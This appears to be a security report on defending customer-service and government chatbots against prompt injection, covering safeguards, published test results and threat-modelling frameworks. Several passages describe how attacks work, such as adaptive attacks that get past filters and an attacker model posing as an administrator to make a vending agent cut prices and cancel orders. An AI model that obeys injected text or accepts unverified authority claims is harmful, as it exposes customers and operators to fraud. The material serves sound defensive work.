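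The system card for Fable 5.1 contains a warning relevant to customer service, where callers have long made false claims of authorisation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. It did so even though it was Anthropic's most robust model against hidden instructions.

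A very low success rate can also reflect the limits of a test. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on office tasks, is the only known benchmark to record any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one successful attack is enough to show that the model was not immune, even though other tests recorded none.

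Experts can also misjudge whether an attack will succeed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two flaws in an OpenAI agent that the company's engineers had thought existing safeguards made impossible to exploit. In 2025, US government researchers used the flaws to take over another user's agent, succeeding 50% of the time.

The repeated-attempt formula also gives a rough estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of success. At GPT-6 Sol's rate for direct injection, the attacker would need about 6,900 attempts, which an operator could make impractical by limiting messages. At its rate for indirect injection, the attacker would need 24, and few support teams would notice that many extra emails. The figure of 24 assumes that attempts are independent, and the tests of Opus 4.5 suggest that the real number would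 vary widely between services.

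## Safeguards and what each can be relied on to stop

Engineers disagree about which safeguards an operator should depend on. Some expect better models and several layers of filters to make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. Others, including David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expect prompt injection to persist despite such improvements, so they focus mainly on limiting what a manipulated model can do. Both groups use many of the same safeguards, and the easiest way to see what each one can and cannot stop is to follow a request through the service.

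### Sign-in, message limits and input guardrails

A rate limit caps how many messages one person can send in a given time. An attacker needs about 6,900 direct injections for an even chance of success against GPT-6 Sol, which would take almost a year at 20 messages a day. For this to work, the operator has to be able to tell people apart, which is the main security benefit of sign-in. Someone with 100 accounts could send the same number of messages in three and a half days.

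*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from tests at Google DeepMind. Sixteen cooperating AI agents planted instructions in the results of a model's tool calls, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to make the model carry out an unrelated action. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios, but all 320 in only 66. A cap of 150 attempts would therefore have stopped 21 of the 34 attacks that succeeded, but not the other 13.

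Limits on chat messages don't stop instructions in an email or a payment reference, or a single believable lie. They can also get in the way of honest people, because requiring sign-in turns away anyone who can't or won't open an account, and a person with a complicated benefits claim may need more messages than the limit allows.

The message then reaches the input guardrail. GOV.UK Chat's guardrail makes an extra model call for every question and returns only a pass or a fail, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. Some operators use a cheaper list of forbidden phrases, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

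Model-based filters are harder to evade than lists, but they can't be relied on to stop an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones. The paper instead used adaptive attacks, in which a person or a program studies each failure and revises the next attempt. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the 12 were filters, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

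The attacking program could see each filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't, so those rates probably overstate what an outsider would achieve. But human attackers with less information also got past the filters. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, because much of the successful text read like an ordinary business instruction, as in the Bunq test. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

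Stricter filters block more legitimate text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 simulated shopping, software and household tasks in which the model had to follow some legitimate outside instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence and none with the ProtectAI filter. Another filter, PromptGuard2, did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, it discarded the whole document containing the injection, including the useful parts, and completion fell to 21%. On a support desk, such a filter could discard a customer's complaint because someone else had added one line to the ticket.

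### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy in which text that a tool returns ranks lowest, below the user's messages. This protection comes with the model and costs the operator little extra.

Training against a fixed collection of attacks works badly. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions inside data, had a reported success rate of 2%, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%. They argue that training gives real protection only if the attacks also improve during training.

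OpenAI has since moved in that direction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacker earned a reward for a valid breach. The defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing the original task, so refusing everything earned them nothing. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise held back from training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, with no safeguards outside the model. On other held-back attacks and tasks, the model resisted between roughly half and 89% of the time.

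The hierarchy helps less when a false claim makes a request look authorised. OpenAI's attacker also targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Such practice is another gap in rate limits, since an attacker with a good enough copy of the target can make its failed attempts on the copy.

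Few developers can afford this kind of training, which used about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Operators who choose a model for its low price may get one with very little resistance to attack. Three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted attack in only one of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios.

Operators can also mark outside text as data in the prompt, which adds almost no overhead. David C recommends this as a way to make attacks harder. Li and colleagues found that one version, Spotlighting, cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 38% to 28% without reducing the number of completed tasks. However, Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 95% of the time. Marking outside text is worth doing, but operators shouldn't weaken any other protection because of it.

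### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Isolation takes the decision about what to do away from any model that has read a stranger's text. The best-known design is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. For the broken kettle, the steps might look like this:

1. A planning model reads only the customer's request and writes a short program. The program looks up the order, reads the courier's note and refunds the original card if the note confirms the damage.
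2. A separate model, which cannot call tools, reads the note and returns the one fact the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the shop's policy.

An instruction hidden in the note cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads the note. The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which the steps stay the same but the note supplies a different card number. They let the policy reject any card number that came from a courier.

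*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, a model with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the model read and wrote nearly three times as much text, which makes each request slower and more expensive.

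CaMeL leaves several gaps. The note can still contain a false statement about whether the kettle arrived broken. CaMeL does not try to prevent misleading text, so a poisoned page could still give a customer the wrong helpline number. The CaMeL paper also shows that information could leak indirectly, for example through the way a program fails.

A more basic problem for a public service is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a shop's customer may be the attacker, and the planning model would then write the attacker's plan. Isolation protects honest customers from outsiders, but the shop needs another safeguard against dishonest customers.

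### Permissions, fixed checks and approvals

Least privilege gives each component only the access its task needs. If the shop's model can look up only the signed-in customer's orders, no wording can make it reveal someone else's. This protection does not depend on recognising an attack, but it can't prevent misuse of the access that remains. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a system permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still cause it to send sensitive data in a plausible message. Removing one part of the lethal trifecta is a form of least privilege, and it usually means giving up a feature that somebody wanted.

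Some tools try to set permissions automatically. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them on every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack designed to fool the rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed also fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. They tested one small model with one type of adaptive attack, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. A retailer with a dozen tools could avoid most of the lost tasks and extra model calls by having an engineer write the permissions once.

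A fixed check is a rule in ordinary code that runs just before an action takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated customer who tried to divert a refund to a PayPal account that had not been used to pay for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow the rule against this, even though the rule was in its system prompt. When code enforced the same rule, the assistant refused the refund and passed the case to a member of staff.

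A good check can block a request without ending the conversation. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid with a gift card wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The code blocked the request and returned the reason, which the model explained to the customer. The customer then accepted a refund to the gift card, which the code allowed. The check takes almost no time, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the customer is.

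Fixed checks work for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as a refund cap or a match between two email addresses. They can't establish whether a kettle arrived broken. They also block customers who deserve an exception, such as someone whose original card has expired, so the operator needs another route for those people. Somebody also has to test the checks, because they can fail, as one did at Instagram.

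Asking the customer to confirm an action helps when the customer is the likely victim. Before a payment leaves an account, the service shows the amount and the recipient and waits for the customer's approval. This can expose an action that came from a hidden instruction, if ordinary software builds the confirmation message from the actual tool call. If the model writes the message, a manipulated model can describe a different payment. Confirmation does not stop a customer who is attacking the shop. It also becomes less reliable when customers have to approve every action, because they soon start approving without reading.

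The operator can also send an action to its own staff for review, which suits unusual refunds and irreversible changes. Reviewers are slow and expensive, and under time pressure they tend to approve the actions they are sent.

### Output guardrails, logs and the off switch

The model's reply still has to pass the output guardrail, which at GOV.UK Chat requires another model call. The guardrail's output shows which of several numbered rules the draft broke, so staff can see what was wrong. Output guardrails would catch many of the replies that embarrassed DPD. They are weak against false answers that look normal, and if the model has already issued a refund, blocking its reply does not reverse the refund.

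Some output controls need no second model. The operator can use ordinary code to remove links to unapproved sites, as Salesforce did after ForcedLeak. It can also hide the model's written reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues found that, against one attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when the attacker could read it.

Logs can help shorten an attack, but they don't prevent one. David C suggests recording tool calls, especially failed ones, and possibly all model inputs and outputs. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a series of refused requests may be the first visible sign of one. Someone has to monitor the logs for this, and the logs also need protecting.

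When monitoring finds an attack, the operator needs a way to switch off one tool without closing the whole service. An automatic version, often called a circuit breaker, restricts a conversation after a set number of violations or reduces everyone's access during a wider attack. It limits damage only from the moment it trips, and a vandal can trigger it on purpose to take the service away from other people.

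Every block or shutdown sends someone elsewhere, so the safeguards should include a fallback channel, such as a staffed phone line or a paper form. The channel needs enough staff to handle the extra demand. Its identity checks need to be as strong as those in the chat, or an attacker could force a shutdown and then use the weaker route.

### Will prompt injection be solved?

The best evidence for optimism is how much recent models have improved. Kurakin and colleagues tested several generations of Gemini as both attacker and defender. When each model faced an attacker built on the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood all 150 attempts in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Defence improved overall even though the attackers also became more capable. Wallace and colleagues expect their method to continue this improvement, because the next attacker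 can learn more from each tougher model.

But the same experiments show why a test in which every attack fails can mislead. None of the three Flash attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios. Testing with only the Flash attackers would have suggested perfect resistance. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also produced excellent results until they faced stronger attacks. More than 500 people took part in the researchers' attack competition, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario.

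The 34 scenarios in which attacks on Gemini 4 Argon eventually succeeded would not necessarily have been thefts in practice. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and their attacks requested harmless actions, some of which the model might have refused had they been dangerous. They did this partly to test resistance to injection separately from knowledge of what is dangerous, and they point out that an attacker can cause harm by combining steps that look innocent. Changing an email address, for example, looks innocent.

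The case for designing around the weakness also has problems. Li and colleagues built tasks that require the model to change its plan as it learns more, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Meta SecAlign: training | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| DRIFT: a plan that can change | 30% | 27% | 1% |
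| Progent: permissions for each task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| CaMeL: a fixed plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3, while the other rows use GPT-4o. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so it was of no practical use on this test. Nasr and colleagues defeated Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, which weakens the case for choosing it based on these results. Li and colleagues used a well-known attack that they acknowledge was relatively weak.

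CaMeL's zero is also weaker evidence against it than it looks. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning. A refund or an address change follows much the same steps every time, so a shop can write the plan and the policy in advance. Requests that don't fit the plan would go to staff.

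However, most of the evidence for these designs comes from tests with fixed attacks, which once made filters look strong too. Narisetty and colleagues consider code harder to beat than a filter because the attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rules already permit, but they don't claim that their small experiment settles the question.

The evidence so far favours the NCSC's position for any service that moves money, discloses records or controls accounts. The developers concede much of it. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved", and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that operators should not rely on hardening the model alone. For a service that only answers questions from official pages, a strong model and two guardrails may well reduce the risk to a tolerable level, because a successful attacker gains little.

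David C's larger worry is that companies will build language models into everything before they consider prompt injection. If they do, he expects a wave of attacks like the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010. By then, many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to change developers' habits. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

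### CivicShield, a layered defence for government chatbots

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a defence specifically for government chatbots. It has seven layers, and Patil tested simplified versions of four.

| Layer | What it does | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access control | Limits what each session can reach and verifies the operator's instructions | No |
| 2. Perimeter | Limits message rates, decodes disguised text and looks for known attack patterns | Yes, without rate limits |
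| 3. Meaning filter | Compares each message with examples of attacks and of government business | Yes |
| 4. Conversation tracking | Adds up a risk score over the whole conversation | Yes |
| 5. Anomaly detection | Looks for conversations that differ from normal ones | Yes |
| 6. Several models | Compares answers from different models on risky questions | No |
| 7. Staff | Reviews or takes over difficult cases | No |

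The paper's most striking figure comes from multiplication. Patil estimates that a gradual attack would get past layers 3, 4, 5 and 7 with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%:

0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

The four inputs are estimates, and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently. But layers 3 to 5 all depend on the meaning of the text, so wording that gets past one will often get past the others. Patil acknowledges this and gives a range that rises to 8.2% when failures are strongly linked. Those figures don't match the paper's formula, which gives about 1.2% at the middle setting, while the table lists 3.5%.

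The simulation gave much weaker results. It covered 716 attacks and 720 harmless conversations or prompts, some written by Patil and others from public test sets. The system could block a message or flag it, which lets it through with extra monitoring.

| Material | Number | Flagged or blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual attacks over many turns, written for the study | 70 | 100% | 100% |
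| HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | 416 | 71.2% | 16.8% |
| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public set | 100 | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| All attacks, including types not listed here | 716 | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| Harmless government conversations | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Other harmless prompts | 570 | 13.7% | 0% |

The 72.9% detection rate includes messages that the system only flagged. It blocked 29.3% of attacks, so about seven in ten would have reached the model. Patil argues that a flag would activate layers 6 and 7, but the simulation did not include them. The perfect score against gradual attacks comes from conversations written for the study, and Patil found that the system did worse on public test sets than on the study's own comparable examples. None of the attackers adapted to the defence.

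Patil reports that the system wrongly blocked 2.9% of harmless material, just inside the target of 3%. All 21 wrongly blocked items were among the 150 government conversations, the only multi-turn items in the harmless set, which makes the rate for those conversations 14%. The overall rate is lower because it includes 570 other items, nearly all of them single prompts from general test sets. Two in five of the government conversations were deliberately written to include security-related wording, so the rate among ordinary citizens might be lower. But a benefits office can't assume that, and people who write about identity theft or a hacked account have good reason to use such words.

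The public test sets mostly contain requests for harmful content. They don't measure whether someone can get another person's records or redirect a payment. The system detected only 40% of JailbreakBench's fraud and deception requests. Patil puts the running cost at about 2.1 times that of an undefended model, excluding staff.

The simulation therefore doesn't support the claim that CivicShield would cut successful attacks by one or two orders of magnitude. It does give some support to tracking risk across a whole conversation, because layer 2's pattern matching missed every gradual attack and layer 4's conversation tracking caught them all. A department could adopt the access controls without waiting for better evidence on the filters, because those controls don't depend on recognising an attack. Before letting the filters block anyone, it would need to run them on its own citizens' conversations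 and count how many honest people they would turn away.

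## The elements of a complete threat analysis

To judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, an operator needs a record of the threats it should stop. Several free frameworks help teams compile one. STRIDE sorts threats into six classes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of common weaknesses, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN for privacy threats. Each leaves out something that matters to a public service, so published threat models often combine them.

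| Framework | What a team gets from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six classes of threat to check against each part of a diagram | The particular ways in which language models fail, and honest mistakes |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten common weaknesses, with remedies | Several ordinary threats, such as impostors and insiders |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Weaknesses of models that act through tools | Services that only answer questions |
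| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, with case studies | Who suffers, and how badly |
| NIST taxonomy | Exact names for attacks, sorted by the attacker's aim | Accidental errors, and how much risk to accept |
| LINDDUN | Seven kinds of privacy threat | Attacks that extract personal data from the model itself |

### What the current editions add

STRIDE still fits language-model services because its classes describe what an attacker achieves, whatever the technology. Moia and colleagues reworded the six classes for language models, so that tampering includes altering the documents a model retrieves, and denial of service includes using up capacity the operator pays for. But a class name is only a cue, and someone who considers "tampering" while looking at a payment reference will write down indirect injection only if they already know about it.

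Shostack + Associates' white paper *PHANTOM-B* offers a companion to STRIDE, a memory aid for threats specific to language models. Teams use this aid for the model and the software directly in front of it, and continue to apply STRIDE to the whole system. The firm considers ordinary data-flow diagrams good enough for the new components.

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its list of security risks for language-model applications in early August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt, flaws in the numerical indexes used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means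 that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Unbounded consumption covers people using a service without limit at the operator's expense, as Alonso did with the comics chatbot.

The 2026 GenAI LLM Top 10 was the first edition for which the project checked practitioners' opinions against a large body of incidents, according to a statement OWASP (2026) published with its announcement. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The incidents made up about a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and practitioners' votes the rest.

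Votes put prompt injection first in OWASP's top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the list if OWASP had counted only incidents. OWASP says few clean examples reach public databases because teams work hard to stop injection. This is plausible, and some successful injections probably go unnoticed, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. An operator who rates prompt injection as likely should therefore record that the rating rests on expert judgement and tests, since the incident count doesn't support it.

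Misinformation, by contrast, is among the most common risks in the incident data but ranks only seventh in OWASP's list. It could easily be the most serious entry for a service that only answers questions about benefits or tax. New York's chatbot showed that misinformation can be a serious problem even without an attacker. OWASP's order is an average over many kinds of business, so a team should use the list to check for omissions and set its own priorities.

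OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications, in which a model plans and acts through tools, in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that it draws on real incidents. According to Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), its categories include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, abusing identities and privileges, and insecure communication between agents. Insecure communication is relevant to the Government Digital Service's experiments with passing users from GOV.UK Chat to a department's own agent. The list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from limiting permissions, because an agent with the right permissions might still have too much freedom to decide when to use them.

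MITRE organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release, so the number of techniques grew by about half in eight months.

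Attackers have not used all of these techniques. In the September release, MITRE began grading each one by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" means that testers have used it effectively on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. CyberDefenders' opening example is an exercise that Microsoft's testers carried out on Microsoft, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. The catalogue is also becoming more useful for testing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ready-made scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that MITRE plans to release.

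*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information or misuse it, with a further class for attacks through suppliers. Prompt injection appears under all four aims. A single entry such as "prompt injection: high" is therefore too broad, because the same technique can make a bank's assistant unusable, give a customer a false answer or disclose account details, and these need different ratings and safeguards.

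Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. They also make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because they think that depends too much on the application.

The seven threats in LINDDUN are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* warns that most companies consider only data disclosure and non-compliance. The other five are also relevant to government services. Detecting, for example, means learning that a record about someone exists, and the existence of a disability claim can reveal a good deal about the claimant. *PriMod4AI* (2026) adds attacks on the model that LINDDUN does not cover, such as membership inference, which reveals whether a model's training data included a particular person's records. An operator that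 rents a general model and never trains it on customers' records faces little risk from those attacks.

LINDDUN and STRIDE conflict over repudiation. STRIDE treats it as a threat because an operator may need to prove who did something. LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as the threat, because a person may suffer if they can't deny having done or said something. GOV.UK Chat's log helps staff expose a forged screenshot, but it also preserves a year of one person's questions about visas or benefits. A team that uses only one of the frameworks will see either a reason to keep the log longer or a reason to delete it sooner, but not both.

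### How published threat models used the frameworks

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a 2023 post by the security consultant GTKlondike, is one of the earliest public examples and is still instructive. It diagrams a hypothetical application with three trust boundaries, between the model and the outside world, the model and its tools, and the model and private data. It then applies STRIDE at each boundary and finds seven weaknesses. It mainly recommends distrusting the model's output as well as the user's input, and controlling access to data outside the model, advice that three years of incidents have supported.

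GTKlondike also listed the assumptions, including that the surrounding application had no conventional faults. The debugging setting that exposed an administrator's login in the SRLabs case would therefore be out of scope. The post includes no likelihoods, risk owners or review date, so it is a good start on "What can go wrong?" and a partial answer to "What are we going to do about it?"

Tete's *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (2024) combines STRIDE with DREAD and applies them to a purpose-built medical chatbot. DREAD rates a threat by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a 2025 conference paper, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi object that Tete named threats without tying them to parts of the system. To act on a threat such as "spoofing", an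 engineer needs to know who could pose as whom, and where in the system.

Nagaraja and Bahsi tied threats to components in their own analysis. Their system, based on an openly available health assistant, has five outside parties, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores, with eight trust boundaries. They checked the relevant STRIDE classes for each type of element, using attack techniques from ATLAS and adding insecure output handling and excessive agency from OWASP, for which they found no equivalent in ATLAS. They applied two classes to outside parties, three to data flows, four to data stores and six to processes, so a full analysis of the system requires

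5 × 2 + 33 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 7 × 6 = 167

separate checks. Nagaraja and Bahsi had room to publish the results for four of the 49 elements. An operator has no page limit but does have a limited number of staff, and would do well to begin with the flows that carry strangers' text and the tools that can cause lasting harm.

How a team draws the model in its diagram also affects which threats it finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on their own system and drew it as a process, to which all six classes apply. If they had drawn it as a data store, they would have missed spoofing and elevation of privilege. They add that a model rented from a supplier would be an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. Many operators rent their models, and a team that followed this convention would have to look for prompt injection in the flows to and from the model, because analysing the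 model itself would no longer lead the team to consider it.

Prompt injection was found both in the text that users send to the web application and inside the model's own processing. A cybersecurity team would normally filter the incoming text, while data scientists would be responsible for the model. The two teams often work separately, so each could reasonably believe that the other was dealing with the problem.

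The paper clearly states three large exclusions. It assumes that the model's output is trustworthy, leaves poisoned training data to contracts with suppliers, and leaves a full privacy analysis to LINDDUN. These are fair limits for a paper about security, but a hospital that copied the analysis without the assumptions would have a threat model that omits the risk of a medical assistant giving wrong advice.

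In a broader systematic review from 2025, Moia and colleagues applied STRIDE, the 2025 OWASP categories and severity scores to four scenarios: developing a chatbot, running one on a user's device, running an application in the cloud, and running an agent. Design choices changed the scores. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 out of 10 in the cloud and 5.0 on a device, where the attacker needs the device itself or malicious software on it.

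Six of the 14 threats in the cloud scenario had no OWASP category: impersonating the user, impersonating the server, insiders, missing logs, reverse engineering, and gaining privileges through ordinary software faults. Impersonating the user scored higher than manipulating the model through a web page (indirect injection), which got 5.9. An operator who used only OWASP's list could therefore have missed a threat that the reviewers considered more severe.

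Moia and colleagues point out that the scale rates insider threats as equally severe whether the operator runs the model itself or rents space from a cloud company, although more people have access in the rented case. They also acknowledge that they did not test their analysis on real deployments and could not measure how much protection several safeguards give together.

### Do these analyses find real flaws?

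Researchers have usually judged threat models by comparing them with an expert's, which is a weak test because experts disagree and overlook things. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used a more objective test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They took two applications that other people had deliberately built with security flaws for training, and counted how many of the known flaws a threat model would have covered. VulnBank is a pretend bank with an AI customer-support feature, and AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's cloud service.

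*ThreMoLIA* (2025) describes a design in which a language model starts from a data-flow diagram and then works through frameworks such as STRIDE, OWASP's list and ATLAS. One study compared its own tool, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates STRIDE threats from a diagram. An expert checked the threats from each tool against a list of flaws that neither tool had received, and marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

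| Known flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, all flaws | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank, AI customer support | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VulnBank, everything else | 35 of 53 | 48 of 53 |
| Total | 39 of 70 | 65 of 70 |

Microsoft's tool missed every flaw in the AI support feature, which is a good reason not to rely on a conventional tool alone for a language-model service. A person using STRIDE might have done better, because its classes are broad enough to include those flaws. In AzureGoat, the tool also missed an insecure direct object reference, a common fault that lets someone see another person's record by changing an identifier in a request. An assistant that opens whichever account a customer claims to own, without checking, has much the same fault.

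The result for ThreMoLIA is less certain. Its developers ran the comparison and counted hits without subtracting false alarms, which would favour a tool that produced a very long list. The best VulnBank result, 58 of 63, came from merging two sets of output that covered 54 and 52 separately. An attempt with only the basic diagram covered 46. The applications might have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The gain from merging suggests that human teams could also improve their coverage simply by having two people list threats separately before they compare notes.

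Other work gives less reason to rely on a language model for threat modelling. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G network threats into STRIDE classes. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. Classifying threats is a different task from finding them, though, and a threat in the wrong class can still warn an engineer. The two results together support using a model to suggest threats that a person then checks.

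*STRIDE-AI* (2026) tested a system by attacking it before and after repairs, and the overall attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The experiment used one small model, Llama-3-8b, in a sandbox with no real users. One repair was to put tags around the text of incoming emails, but adaptive attackers have beaten similar marking, so the 15% applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. They also note that their risk scores depend on judgement, so two analysts might score the same threat differently.

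Finding planted flaws in two training applications is encouraging, but these experiments don't show how many flaws a threat model would find in a working benefits service. An operator has to test its own service to learn that.

### The twelve elements

Based on the frameworks, the published threat models and incidents such as the Instagram takeovers, a complete threat analysis needs twelve elements, and no single framework includes all of them.

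| Element | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scope and level of service | What the service is for, whether it answers, reads or acts, and what the analysis excludes |
| Assets | Money, records, entitlements, logs, system prompts and accurate answers |
| Data flows and trust boundaries | Where text goes, and who could have written it |
| Attackers | What each wants and can already reach, including staff and suppliers |
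| Entry paths | Chat, telephone, email, retrieved documents, staff tools and administrative pages |
| Harms and those affected | Who suffers, including people who never use the service, and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Likelihood, with its evidence | The estimate, and the test, incident or opinion behind it |
| Safeguards and assumptions | What each safeguard should stop, and what has to be true for it to work |
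| Remaining risk and its owner | What could still happen, and the named person who has accepted it |
| Tests | How to check each important safeguard, and the result to expect |
| Incident response | Who can switch off which tool, and how to trace, tell and compensate the people affected |
| Review triggers | Which changes reopen the analysis |

The elements are most useful when each threat has an entry that connects them. If attackers are listed on one page and safeguards on another, readers can't see when no safeguard protects a particular asset from a particular attacker.

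MITRE's three grades are a convenient way to record the evidence for a threat's likelihood. Criminals took over Instagram accounts through an assistant, so that threat is realized. The injection through a Bunq payment reference is demonstrated, because testers made it work on the bank's own assistant but nobody has reported a theft. The grades do not measure frequency, since a realized technique may have happened only once and a demonstrated one may soon become common. If the evidence is a test, the entry also needs the model's name, the number of attempts and the attacker's skill, because each can change the result severalfold.

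Assumptions deserve as much attention as threats, because attacks often succeed through a false assumption. The team can turn many assumptions into tests. For example, an engineer can set up an automatic nightly check that the records system returns only the signed-in person's claim. No such check can confirm that a supplier keeps its training data clean, but the team can ask what the contract requires and who would notice a breach. For every subject the analysis excludes, the record should name the other document or team that covers it.

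The remaining risk should be owned by someone with the power to withhold the feature. In a council, that might be the head of the benefits service, who is accountable for missed payments, and probably not the supplier or the engineer who built the assistant. NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk, so the owner has to decide what is tolerable and needs to see the worst realistic case in plain language as well as a score.

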